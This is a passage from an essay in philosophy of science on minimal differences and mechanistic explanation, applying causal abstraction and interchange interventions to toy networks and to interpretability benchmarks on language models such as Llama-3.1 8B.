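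Without a restriction, this procedure would also lead to a catch-all. "Either a rock or a sonic boom hit the window" is weaker than "A rock hit the window" but still entails that the window broke. Strevens therefore requires the processes that an explanation groups together to be close neighbours according to fundamental physics. Critics doubt that physics provides a principled way to decide which processes are close neighbours. Angela Potochnik also points out that ecologists are content to apply the same equations to many kinds of predator and prey, although lions hunting zebras and spiders catching flies are presumably not close neighbours. Strevens accepts such explanations if scientists treat the differing details as a black box, but he thinks that filling in those details would make the explanation deeper.

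Strevens looks for the least we have to keep for the outcome to follow, whereas a minimal difference is the least we have to change for the foil to follow. If we extend his procedure from events to the network's capacity, we get a description of what each unit does, without the exact numbers. That description includes h1, but we can state a minimal difference from inclusive or without mentioning h1.

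### How much detail mechanists want

Craver called Hodgkin and Huxley's original model of the action potential a "mechanism sketch" because it gave a role to channels in the nerve cell's membrane without specifying the molecular mechanisms that open and close them. Critics took him to mean that more relevant detail always makes an explanation better, and replied that leaving detail out can improve an explanation, or at least do it no harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies holding this view. He acknowledges that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons for omitting details. Siegel and Craver require only that a constitutive explanation reveal something about the mechanism, and they deny that every added detail makes it more explanatory.

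Craver and David Kaplan hold that what is explained is a contrast, and that a complete explanation includes all and only the relevant factors. This standard is close to minimality, but when the foil is inclusive "or", completeness requires all five parameters that could have made the difference, while a single minimal difference involves only one.

Without some limit, "all the relevant factors" could include individual atoms. Mechanists usually prefer to explain the behaviour of a gas by its molecules rather than by its temperature and pressure alone. But they don't demand the exact forces between the molecules, although these forces make some difference to that behaviour. Woodward points out that finer details can become irrelevant once we know the coarser facts. In a network running on a chip, for example, the exact voltage in h2's circuit makes no further difference to y once we know whether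 h2 fires. This is a good reason to leave the voltage out, and it doesn't depend on choosing a preferred level in advance. Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini likewise hold that abstraction is part of even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation.

There is still the matter of which parts to mention. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, compares the textbook account of how a neuron passes on a chemical signal with three accounts that are accurate but bad:

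- One goes by way of a slight vibration of the cell membrane, a side effect that influences nothing later in the process.
- One divides the neuron into four large chunks and describes how each changes the next.
- One describes the neuron atom by atom.

Minimality excludes the vibration, because stopping it wouldn't change the signal, but it still allows the chunks. Disabling one chunk is a single change that would block the signal, and so is disabling one type of channel. We need some other reason to think that channels are better parts than quarters of a neuron, and Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists have promised such a reason but not yet given it.

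### Different questions and real disagreements

Some of these disputes disappear once we ask what each side is trying to explain. Siegel and Craver imagine that Anna heats her balloon with a hairdryer and it pops. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, helps to explain why the balloon popped. It can't explain why gases expand when heated, because it describes that fact. Woodward and Michael Rescorla had criticised mechanists for implying that such laws explain nothing. Siegel and Craver answer that mechanists accept that the law explains the popping and deny only that it explains itself.

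Elliott Sober's view of smoking may be another case. He thinks the particular carcinogens in smoke explain lung cancer more deeply than smoking does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that any one carcinogen accounts for only a narrow subset of cases. Sober may well be right about one patient's cancer, but smoking better explains why the disease is so common among smokers. Blanchard thinks even a catch-all list of everything that makes pigeons peck would be a perfectly good reply to the general question "Why do pigeons peck?"

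The conflict between depth and minimality is also largely of this kind. A deep generalisation suits someone who wants to know what a capacity depends on, while a minimal difference suits someone who wants to know why the system has this capacity rather than a particular alternative.

Other disagreements are harder to resolve. Suppose biologists discover that a type of neural circuit they have already explained occurs in many more animals. Woodward thinks the discovery wouldn't deepen their explanation of the original circuit. Brad Weslake thinks one theory can explain the same thing more deeply than another if it applies to a wider variety of possible systems. Strevens would presumably count such variety against a theory when the systems are physically very different. For constitutive explanation, Woodward seems right. Learning that other networks compute exclusive or in the same way adds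 nothing to our knowledge of which changes would make this one compute inclusive or.

### What the shared parts do

We learn little from a minimal difference about the parts the two mechanisms share. If all we know is that the exclusive-or network differs from an inclusive-or network in its weight on h2, we can't say why either network gives 1 when one input is on. In both networks, h1 is responsible for that output, but it is part of the background for this foil.

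We can include the shared parts by changing the foil. If we ask why the network computes exclusive or rather than never firing, one minimal difference is setting h1's weight in the rule for y to 0. With enough foils, each of the nine weights and thresholds appears in some answer. But these answers still don't explain how the network works, because each covers one change with everything else in place and none describes how the units work together. For that we need the three equations, which also let us work out all nine answers and the combined effect of several changes.

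Blanchard discusses a case in which we need both a general condition and a specific difference. Bridges connect four islands, and nobody can cross every bridge exactly once and finish where they started. A theorem rules out such a tour if any island has an odd number of bridges, and two of these islands do. Blanchard thinks someone who knew only that at least one island has an odd number wouldn't fully understand why the tour is impossible, because they couldn't tell which islands to alter. Naming the two islands isn't enough either. Building a single bridge between them would make the tour possible, but removing one bridge from each might not, because the other two islands might end up with odd numbers. Without the general condition, we couldn't see why the first change works and the second might not.

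## Causal abstraction in neural networks

The exclusive-or network's three equations explain it well partly because there are only three. The language model Llama-3.1 8B has about eight billion weights. We could write an equation for every unit in it, so in one sense, as Geiger and colleagues point out, we already know all the low-level causal facts about such a model. But nobody could learn how it adds two numbers by reading those equations. A minimal difference stated in weights could likewise be correct but leave us with no idea what those weights do.

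Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of neural networks, look for a short algorithm that the network carries out. An algorithm can give the same outputs as the network without matching what happens inside it. To rule this out, causal abstraction requires interventions on the algorithm's steps to have the same effects as interventions on the matching parts of the network.

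### Why single neurons are poor units

In the exclusive-or network, h2 fires exactly when both inputs are on, so it is easy to say what it represents. But many neurons in trained networks are *polysemantic*, meaning each helps represent several different things. Researchers have known this since the 1980s.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example. A network has two inputs, and its output should be 1 only when both are 1. Between them sit two neurons, n1 and n2, which hold the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

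| x1 | x2 | n1 | n2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

Both neurons respond to both inputs. Suppose both inputs are on and we want the output to behave as if x1 were off. We have to move n1 from 1.28 to 0.34 and n2 from 0.60 to 0.94. If we set n1 to 0 and leave n2 alone, the output unit receives the pair of values it would receive if x1 were −0.20 and x2 were 0.56, and no actual input produces that pair. So changing one neuron alters the values of both x1 and x2 that the neurons encode, much as changing one of Spirtes's recoded variables moved both particles.

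Single weights are no better, because a weight only determines how strongly one such mixture affects another. But if we rotate the coordinates back by 20 degrees, each new coordinate represents one input, and switching x1 off is a single change again.

### Two models and a map between them

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, worked out much of the early theory, starting from a definition that Rubenstein and colleagues had published the year before. One of their examples is a vote on a proposition. There are 99 voters in three groups of 33, and the campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. We can use it to build up the definition in four steps:

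1. **Two causal models.** The low-level model has a variable for each advertisement, each voter and the total vote. The high-level model has the advertisements, the number of votes in favour from each group, and the winner.
2. **An alignment.** This says which low-level variables go with each high-level variable, and which of their values go with which of its values. The 33 voters in a group go with that group's total. If 20 of them vote in favour, the total is 20.
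3. **Matching interventions.** Once we have the alignment, we can work out which low-level interventions have a high-level counterpart. Fixing the votes of a whole group sets that group's total. Fixing one person's vote doesn't set any total to a definite number, so it has no counterpart.
4. **Agreement.** We can intervene on the low-level model, let it run and translate the result upwards. Or we can translate the intervention upwards and let the high-level model run. Both routes have to end in the same place.

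If L is the low-level model, H the high-level one and *i* any low-level intervention with a counterpart, the fourth step requires:

τ(Run(L after *i*)) = Run(H after ω(*i*))

Here τ translates states and ω translates interventions. If we allowed no interventions, the equation would only require the two models to agree when nobody interferes with them.

Rubenstein and colleagues let us choose ω separately from τ, and Beckers and Halpern show that this is too permissive. Take two models that each have variables X1 and X2. In the first, X2 copies X1. In the second, X1 and X2 have separate causes and don't affect each other. Suppose we allow only interventions that set X1 in the first model, and only interventions that set both variables to the same value in the second. If we match these interventions, each model qualifies as an abstraction of the other, although X1 causes X2 in only one of them.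 Beckers and Halpern avoid this by deriving ω from τ. They also require that at least one low-level state maps to every high-level state, because otherwise the supposedly simpler model could contain extra detail.

Beckers and Halpern's most demanding notion is *constructive abstraction*. It puts each low-level variable into at most one group, matches each group with one high-level variable, and ignores the rest. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as perhaps the paradigmatic kind of causal abstraction. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, given some minor technical conditions, an abstraction is constructive if every possible high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of abstractions that are not constructive, which count against the conjecture unless the technical conditions exclude them.

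We can't group variables however we like. Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing three variables with their sum when different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. Total cholesterol fails for this reason in Spirtes and Scheines's first example. A grouping can also fail less obviously. Suppose a low-level model gives an object's mass, velocity and height, and a high-level model gives its kinetic and potential energy. Mass contributes to both energies, so setting the mass alone may change both, but neither takes a definite value until we know the velocity and height. Beckers and Halpern get a useful abstraction by allowing only interventions that set all three low-level variables at once or none of them. So we have to say which interventions we allow before we can ask whether one model abstracts another.

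### Testing "or, but not and"

The exclusive-or network seems to follow a simple algorithm:

- OR := 1 if at least one input is on
- AND := 1 if both inputs are on
- Answer := 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0

We align h1 with OR, h2 with AND and y with Answer. Geiger and colleagues don't discuss this network, but we can apply their standard test, which uses an *interchange intervention*. We run the network on one input, the base, while setting part of the network to the value it takes on another input, the source. We then do the same to the algorithm and compare the outputs.

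Let the base be (1,0) and the source (1,1). Without intervention, both the network and the algorithm output 1 on the base. On the source, h2 is 1, so we put that value into the network's run on the base. Then h1 and h2 are both 1, the sum at y is 0, and the network outputs 0. In the algorithm, we likewise set AND to its source value of 1. OR is still 1, so the algorithm also outputs 0.

The network and the algorithm agree on all sixteen pairs of base and source inputs for h2 and all sixteen for h1. They also agree when we interchange both units at once, taking their values from two different sources. Some interchanges produce a combination of values that no input produces. For example, if we take h2's value from the run on (1,1) and put it into the run on (0,0), h2 fires while h1 is silent. The sum at y is then −1, so y stays silent, as the algorithm predicts when AND is 1 and OR is 0.

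Interchange interventions set a component only to values it has on some input. This matters more in a large network, where an arbitrary value might put a neuron in a state it never enters, which would teach us little about how the network normally works. Interchange interventions also save us from writing out the value map by hand, because we match the state a group of neurons has on an input with the value the algorithm's variable has on that input.

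Exhaustive checking soon requires a lot of computation. Geiger and colleagues build a network by hand for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the task is to determine whether the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. With three possible shapes in four positions, there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources. A computer can still check all of these, but it can't check every sentence that a language model might be given, so researchers test a sample.

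### The right answers by the wrong steps

Another algorithm also computes exclusive or:

- LEFT := 1 if x1 is on and x2 is off
- RIGHT := 1 if x2 is on and x1 is off
- Answer := 1 if LEFT or RIGHT is 1

The alternative mechanism has the same truth table, so we can't rule it out by looking at outputs. Suppose someone claims that h1 computes LEFT. Both are 1 on (1,0), but on (0,1) h1 is 1 and LEFT is 0.

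The alignment fails when (0,0) is the base and (0,1) is the source. In the network, h1 becomes 1 while h2 stays at 0, so y fires. But in the algorithm, LEFT is 0 on the source and RIGHT is 0 on the base, so the answer is 0. Geiger and colleagues warn more generally that we can't say what a state means if two inputs put the same neurons into that state but give the algorithm's variable different values.

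Aligning LEFT with h2, or with both hidden units together, wouldn't help. Each unit has the same value on (1,0) as on (0,1), so the network's first step loses the information about which input was on.

An alignment can also be partly right, so researchers use a score. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If we align h1 with OR, the accuracy is 100%. If we align it with LEFT, it is 10 out of 16, or 62.5%:

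| Base | Sources on which the outputs agree | Number |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0), (1,0) | 2 |
| (0,1) | (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 3 |
| (1,0) | (0,0), (1,0) | 2 |
| (1,1) | (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) | 3 |

The score depends on which pairs we test. When the base and the source are the same input, the interchange changes nothing, so the score measures only whether the two models have the same truth table. LEFT gets all four of those pairs right, but only six of the other twelve. A researcher who sampled pairs carelessly could therefore make a bad alignment look good. The score is also an average, and Geiger and colleagues mention an alternative that measures the worst mismatch instead.

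An older technique uses a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some property of the input from the network's internal states. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a probe can find information that plays no causal role. In the exclusive-or network, we could add a unit that copies h2 and has no outgoing connections. A probe would predict AND perfectly from this unit, but interchanging its value would never change the output.

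Their own method for trained networks is to write down a candidate algorithm, search for an alignment between it and the network, and test that alignment with interchange interventions. They illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y at some location and then adds z. To test this, we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the state at that location with its state on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3, which is 12, instead of 6.

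They then applied the method to two networks that judge how two sentences are logically related, for instance whether the second follows from the first. The sentences contain several words such as "every", "some" and "not", which makes the task hard. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% right, and its causal structure partly matched that of a logical algorithm for the task. A simpler network got 46% right and showed no such match. This fits the idea that the BERT network succeeded because of the structure it had learned, but a comparison of only two networks is limited evidence.

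### Ten copies of one unit

Suppose we replace h2 with ten units that each fire when both inputs are on, and give each one a weight of −0.1 in the rule for y. With both inputs on, h1 contributes 1 to the sum at y and the ten units together contribute −1, so y does not fire. The network still computes exclusive or, and "or, but not and" still describes how it does so. We only have to change the alignment so that all ten units correspond to AND.

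We can turn off AND in the algorithm by holding one variable at 0, but in the network we have to hold ten units at 0. Holding nine at 0 is not enough, because the remaining copy keeps the sum at 0.9, just below the threshold. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, h2 had responsibility 1 for y being off when both inputs were on, but each of the ten copies has responsibility 1/10.

The alignment therefore determines what counts as one change. Silencing AND is ten times as big a change as before if we count the network's units, but the same size if we count the algorithm's variables. Counting variables seems better for a constitutive explanation of why the network computes exclusive rather than inclusive or, because the copies together do one job, which hasn't changed. An engineer who has to disable the units one at a time may reasonably prefer to count units. Beckers and Halpern's voters raise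 the same issue, since setting one group's total means fixing 33 votes.

But the network has more than one correct alignment. We could write an algorithm with two variables, AND1 and AND2, either of which can silence the answer, and align each with five copies. This algorithm passes every interchange test, but silencing both variables takes two interventions. We could also ignore everything between the inputs and the output, which gives a legitimate abstraction with no AND to silence. We can use causal abstraction to reject LEFT, but to choose between one AND and two we need another reason, such as wanting the simplest algorithm that still includes the step we are asking about.

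The count also depends on how we translate values. Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment can be built by dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values. Merging the ten copies gives one variable with 1,024 values, one for each combination of copies on and off. The inputs produce only two of these, all on and all off. If we construct the alignment from interchange interventions, the other 1,022 have no meaning at the high level.

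Beckers and Halpern require every combination of low-level values to correspond to a high-level value. We can meet this requirement by treating AND as 1 whenever at least one copy fires, since a single copy is enough to keep y silent. Then 1,023 combinations correspond to 1 and one corresponds to 0. We can switch AND on by holding one copy at 1, but to switch it off we need to hold all ten at 0. So even with the grouping fixed, the number of low-level interventions needed to change a high-level variable can depend on the direction of the change.

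After copying h2, we can still get inclusive or by changing one weight. We can raise h1's weight in the rule for y from 1 to 2, or raise a single copy's weight from −0.1 to 0.9 so that it cancels out the other nine. If we counted only parameters, the old and new networks would be equally far from inclusive or, and we would miss how many units now carry AND.

### Directions instead of neurons

So far, we have put whole neurons into groups. This doesn't work for the rotated network, where n1 and n2 each carry part of both inputs. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to cover such cases.

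Their solution relies on their test of whether operations can be reordered and overridden like ordinary settings of variables. If a family of operations passes, they call it an *intervention algebra*, and they prove that any such family has the same structure as ordinary settings of some set of variables. We can therefore treat the targets of these operations as variables, even if no single neuron corresponds to any of them.

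The rotated network has two such targets. One operation sets the x1 direction to a chosen value by adjusting n1 and n2 together, and another does the same for x2. We can perform them in either order, and setting the x1 direction again overrides the first setting. We can therefore redescribe the network with a variable for each direction, and we lose no information because we can rotate back. Geiger and colleagues call this kind of redescription a *bijective translation*. We then group the new variables and test the alignment as before. To interchange a direction, we translate the neurons' values, swap the value for that direction and translate back.

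Trained networks often need to be translated before their parts can be matched with the steps of an algorithm. The obvious algorithm for hierarchical equality compares the two items in the first pair, does the same for the second pair, and then compares the results. Researchers couldn't match these steps with groups of neurons in a network that was trained on the task rather than built by hand. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that rotating the space of a hidden layer was enough to reveal them. The theory also permits translations far more complicated than a rotation, but if we put no limit on them, almost any algorithm will fit a network.

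### Finding a variable in a language model

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. In one part, a researcher proposes a variable in an algorithm and says where a language model stores it. The benchmark then measures interchange intervention accuracy.

The hypothesis for two-digit addition is that the model carries the one, as schoolchildren do. Take 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source. The base has a one to carry, because 7 + 5 is 12, and the source doesn't. If we replace the base's carry with the source's, the algorithm gives 32 instead of 42. If the researcher has found where the language model represents the carry, the same replacement there should make the model answer 32 too.

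For multiple-choice science questions, the hypothesis is that the model first computes the position of the right answer and then retrieves the letter at that position. The benchmark separates the steps by using sources with different letters and a different correct position. Suppose the base labels its choices A to D and the third is correct, while the source labels them W to Z and the second is correct. If we transplant the position from the source, the algorithm outputs B, the second letter in the base, whereas if we transplant the answer letter, it outputs X.

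The main method is *distributed alignment search*, which learns a set of directions in the model's internal states. It starts from random directions and adjusts them to make interchange intervention accuracy on training examples as high as possible. A simpler method learns which individual neurons to select. A third selects from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks internal states down into a large number of candidate features. The scores are percentages, averaged over the model's layers, with the best layer in brackets:

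| Variable | Model | Learned directions | Selected neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer | Gemma-2 2B | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 70 (89) |
| Letter of the answer | Llama-3.1 8B | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) |
| Position of the answer | Gemma-2 2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) |
| Position of the answer | Llama-3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) |
| Carried one | Gemma-2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) |
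| Carried one | Llama-3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that distributed alignment search works best overall and that autoencoder features are no better than plain neurons. The results for position are fairly good evidence that the models represent the answer's position separately from its letter. The evidence for carrying is much weaker. Llama answers 96% of the additions correctly, yet the best alignment predicts its response to an interchange only 65% of the time. The low score could mean that Llama adds in some other way, or that it carries the one but stores it in a form that none of these methods can find.

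The scores also leave out the models' mistakes, because Mueller and colleagues removed every example where the model got the base or the source wrong. This matters most for Gemma, which gets only 65% of the additions right. "Carry the one" might describe how a model gets additions right without explaining why it gets others wrong.

Later in 2025, researchers competed on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods that use non-linear functions. However, the added flexibility of these functions also makes it easier to fit an algorithm that the model doesn't implement.

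Another part of the benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits, provides a different way to count the ten copies. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is enough for a task. Mueller and colleagues measure a circuit's size by counting connections between components, and if a circuit uses only some of a component's neurons, they count only that fraction of each connection. If we treat the ten copies as one component, its connection to y counts as one, and each copy counts as a tenth. This matches the count of high-level variables without needing an algorithm, but we still have to decide that the copies form one component.

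### Computation, causation and constitution

Scientists often explain behaviour by saying that a brain or a machine carries out some computation. Philosophers have found it hard to say what this means, because on a loose enough definition a rock carries out every computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose an answer based on causal abstraction. They argue that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some suitable translation.

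Geiger, Harding and Icard don't think that every true statement of this kind explains much. They imagine a circuit for hierarchical equality that works out the final answer in one step from all four objects. It also checks whether the first pair match, but never uses the result. We can still translate this circuit into the step-by-step algorithm. To set "the first pair match" to true, we replace two of the circuit's rules, fixing the unused result at 1 and making the final answer depend only on whether the second pair match. The circuit then behaves as the algorithm would. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that the circuit does implement the algorithm. But many people would hesitate to explain the circuit's success this way, which Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute to what we expect of a good explanation.

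Among other things, we expect an algorithm to help us predict what a system will do in new situations. If a child uses the step-by-step method to solve hierarchical equality with shapes and faces, we would expect her to solve it with arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down. We have no such reason to expect this of the one-step circuit. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that an algorithm supports such predictions only if the system stores the algorithm's variables in a form natural to how the system works.

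They also suggest that the algorithm with the highest interchange intervention accuracy may not explain the network best. Suppose a network follows the step-by-step algorithm except for one pair of objects, which it wrongly treats as matching. A new algorithm with that exception built in would fit perfectly, but we might learn more from the simpler one, because it lets us say that the network has made a mistake and where.

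Geiger, Harding and Icard treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, as Hilary Putnam and David Chalmers did. They acknowledge that others, including Gualtiero Piccinini, reject this view. They rely on the interventionist view of explanation that Woodward and Ylikoski defend, but they don't ask whether the relation between a network and its algorithm is constitutive in Ylikoski's sense.

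Within the algorithm, AND affects the answer, and that is ordinary causation. The relation between AND and the ten copies is different. The copies don't cause AND to be 1 a moment later, and nobody could change AND without changing at least one of them. One unit could also have done the same job, just as different molecular structures can make things fragile. In these respects, the copies relate to AND much as a capacity's basis relates to the capacity.

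Causal abstraction is not the same as constitution, though. As Geiger, Harding and Icard stress, it is a relation between two models, so we have to describe a brain or a chip with a causal model before we can apply it. It can also hold where nothing is part of anything else. An object's mass and velocity determine its kinetic energy, for example, but are not components of it. And because a bijective translation works in both directions, the rotated and unrotated networks are abstractions of each other, whereas constitution runs in only one direction, as when an engine helps to make up a car. A constitutive explanation also requires the low-level variables to describe the system's parts and their organisation, and the high-level model to describe what the whole system can do.

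## Finding smallest differences in trained networks

We found the minimal differences in the exclusive-or network by going through its nine weights and thresholds by hand. Nobody could do this for Llama-3.1 8B. Even changing only two of its eight billion weights would leave about 32 billion billion pairs to try, each with many possible new values. Researchers therefore need a way to search for a smallest difference, and some reason to believe that no smaller one exists than the one they find.

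### Understanding as the ability to make small repairs

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik suggested that understanding a system means being able to fix it. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, turn this idea into a formal definition with four parts:

- **System.** The system is a network of nodes. At each time step, every node computes a new value from its own value, the values of the nodes that feed into it, and sometimes part of the input.
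- **Intervention.** One intervention changes the function that one node computes at one time step.
- **Target.** The target is a set of input–output behaviours, any of which would do. For a patient with an addiction, it might include every behaviour in which the drug no longer produces a reward.
- **Test.** Anyone who claims to have reverse engineered the system must supply a program no longer than M bits. Given any target on an agreed list, the program must output a smallest set of interventions that reaches it, or report that no set of L or fewer interventions will. The program may also try out up to Q sets of interventions and learn whether each one works.

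This fills in all three blanks in the schema for a minimal difference. The target is the foil, the definition determines which interventions we may make, and we measure the size of a difference by counting its interventions.

The limit on the program's length stops people from passing the test with a large table of answers. In one example, a message travels along the diagonal of a square grid of nodes, and the goal is to deliver it to some other node. A table would need an entry for every node. Someone who has noticed the diagonal needs only a short rule, which is to carry the message along a shortest path from the diagonal to the chosen node. This partly answers the worry that a single minimal difference teaches us little about a mechanism. Someone who can use a short description to work out the smallest difference for every foil on a long list probably knows how the parts work together.

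Counting individual interventions is less suitable for explaining capacities. In the exclusive-or network, each unit computes only once per input, so counting interventions gives the same answer as counting changed rules, and the network is one intervention away from computing "and". But in a network that runs for a hundred time steps, keeping one unit silent throughout would take a hundred interventions, even though it changes only one rule. It seems better to count a lasting change to a rule as one change.

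Gurushankar and Grover use a toy version of the brain's reward network to show how much we need to know to find a smallest set. The nucleus accumbens contains a "hotspot" for addiction and a "coldspot" that weakens the response to addictive stimuli. The nucleus accumbens sends one signal to the prefrontal cortex and another to the orbitofrontal cortex. Suppose the hotspot's signal is 10 and we want both outgoing signals to be half that.

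The signal to the prefrontal cortex is the hotspot's signal minus the coldspot's, so the coldspot has to contribute 5. If the signal to the orbitofrontal cortex is also a difference, one intervention on the common source of the coldspot's signals is enough. But if the orbitofrontal signal is the hotspot's signal divided by the coldspot's, the coldspot has to contribute 2 to it, and we may need two separate interventions.

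In both versions, the hotspot raises the outgoing signals and the coldspot lowers them. A neuroscientist who knew only this couldn't tell whether the smallest difference was one change or two. Gurushankar and Grover think we similarly don't know which functions the nodes in the real reward network compute.

They see no natural reason to look for minimal interventions in artificial networks. Every extra location in a brain may require surgery, but an engineer can simply edit a network on a computer. In constitutive explanation, however, we have a different reason to look for minimal interventions: we want to leave out changes that do nothing.

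### Limits on any search

Gurushankar and Grover also prove that no single method can reverse engineer every system in a certain broad class. They rely on Rice's theorem, a result from 1953 about properties of what a program does. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some method could reverse engineer every system in the class.
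2. Take any computer program. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that networks whose units hold fractions of unlimited precision can simulate any program, so we can build a network that behaves like this one.
3. Ask for the smallest set of interventions that would give the network a behaviour with the property in question.
4. If the answer is that no interventions are necessary, the program already has the property. Any other answer means that it doesn't. The method would therefore decide what Rice proved no algorithm can decide.

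The proof assumes that nodes can take infinitely many values, that a computer can calculate each node's function, and that the target includes some possible behaviours and excludes others. The program that proposes interventions can be any length, but it can't test them on the system.

The proof depends only on whether a set is empty, not on its size. So the difficulty lies in finding out what a system does, before we count any changes. Gurushankar and Grover prove similar results for two definitions that don't involve interventions. No method can determine, for every system of this kind, whether a given node is ever active, or whether the system approximates a given function to within a fixed factor.

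If nodes can take only finitely many values, these reverse engineering problems become decidable. An ordinary computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so the proof doesn't show that a search must fail in an actual trained network. But the search may still take far too long.

Finding the smallest difference can be hard even in networks with a simple structure. Suppose we can disable any unit in a network's first layer. Each second-layer unit fires when two particular first-layer units both fire, and the output fires if any second-layer unit does. Some input makes the whole first layer fire, so to keep the output silent on every input, we have to disable at least one unit in each pair. If the pairs are A and B, B and C, and A and C, we have to disable two units. In larger networks of this kind, finding the smallest set is the vertex cover problem, and no known method solves every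 case quickly.

Checking a proposed set can also be slow, because a capacity covers every input, and a network with 100 on/off inputs can receive about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as computationally prohibitive on larger models, citing Adolfi and colleagues (2025). In practice, researchers rely on shortcuts, many of which test one component at a time.

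### What tests on single components miss

One such shortcut is activation patching, which amounts to an interchange intervention on one component. For example, a researcher runs a language model on "The managers", copies the state of one component into a run on "The manager", and checks whether "are" becomes more likely as the next word. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that such tests go wrong in two predictable ways.

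Interventions on one part at a time miss causes when several parts are each enough to produce the same effect. In the network with ten copies of h2, for example, if a researcher silences one copy while both inputs are on, the other nine keep y silent. She gets the same result whichever copy she chooses, and might conclude that none of them matters.

She could instead remove units one at a time, putting back any whose removal changes the capacity. She would then remove nine copies and leave the tenth, which is enough to keep y silent. Which copy she leaves depends on the order she tries them in, so she would end up with one of ten equally small circuits, all of which compute exclusive or.

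The smallest circuit is also a poor guide to the smallest difference. It contains one copy, but to make the network compute inclusive or by silencing copies, she has to silence all ten.

Mueller's other problem is that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. He survives because he ducks, and he ducks because of the boulder. But his survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since he would also have survived if it had never moved.

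The original exclusive-or network behaves the same way if one switch controls both inputs. Turning the switch on makes h1 fire, which would make y fire on its own, but it also makes h2 fire, which keeps y silent. With the switch off, y would also have been silent.

Mueller cites Halpern for the result that dependence does pass from A to C through B if B lies on every path from A to C and A can bring about every value of B. The switch and h2 don't meet this condition, because the switch also affects y through h1. Mueller doubts that single neurons in large networks often meet it, because there are usually many other paths.

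This affects what researchers find in real models. Marks and colleagues looked for the features that lead Pythia-70M, a small language model, to continue a numbered list with the right number. Their method kept only features that affected the final output. They found a feature in one of the later layers that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained how the model computes that item.

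Mueller repeated the search to find what affected that feature. He found features for particular numbers, which led to features for sequences of numbers in any order, and then to features for increasing sequences. He also found features for citations with numbers in them, which may only reflect the texts he used. If researchers include every local dependence of this kind, the explanation soon becomes too long to understand. Mueller recommends searching with more varied texts and testing the results on controlled variations of those texts.

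Which features belong in the smallest difference depends on the foil. To explain why the model outputs 4 rather than 3, we can leave out features that make no difference to that contrast. But to explain why it recognises increasing sequences rather than any list of numbers, we are looking for the earlier features.

### How unrestricted alignments fit any algorithm

Researchers could avoid some of these difficulties by aligning a network with a short algorithm and looking for the smallest difference there. They would then have to trust the alignment. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this trust is unjustified if we allow any translation of a layer's states that we can reverse, however complicated. Given five conditions, every algorithm for a task then passes every interchange test on every network that solves the task. The conditions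 are:

- **Countable inputs.** One could list the possible inputs, as one can in principle list all finite strings of text.
- **No lost information.** Two different inputs never put a layer into the same state.
- **Available outputs.** In every layer, each possible output has some state that would lead to it.
- **Enough room.** The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
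- **Success.** The network gives the right answer on every input.

The proof uses the freedom to choose a translation. No layer loses information about the input, so a translation can recover from a layer's state whatever the algorithm would have computed by that point. An interchange produces a mixture of values from different runs, and the algorithm gives some output for that mixture. The translation only has to match the mixture with a network state that leads to the same output. Interchanges produce at most countably many mixtures, and uncountably many states lead to each output, so an unused state is always available.

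The exclusive-or network doesn't meet the second condition, because its hidden units are in the same state on (1,0) and (0,1), which is why we could reject the claim that it computes LEFT. But Sutter and colleagues argue that larger networks come close to meeting the condition. They also prove that, if we ignore rounding, language models of a common design almost certainly meet it before training.

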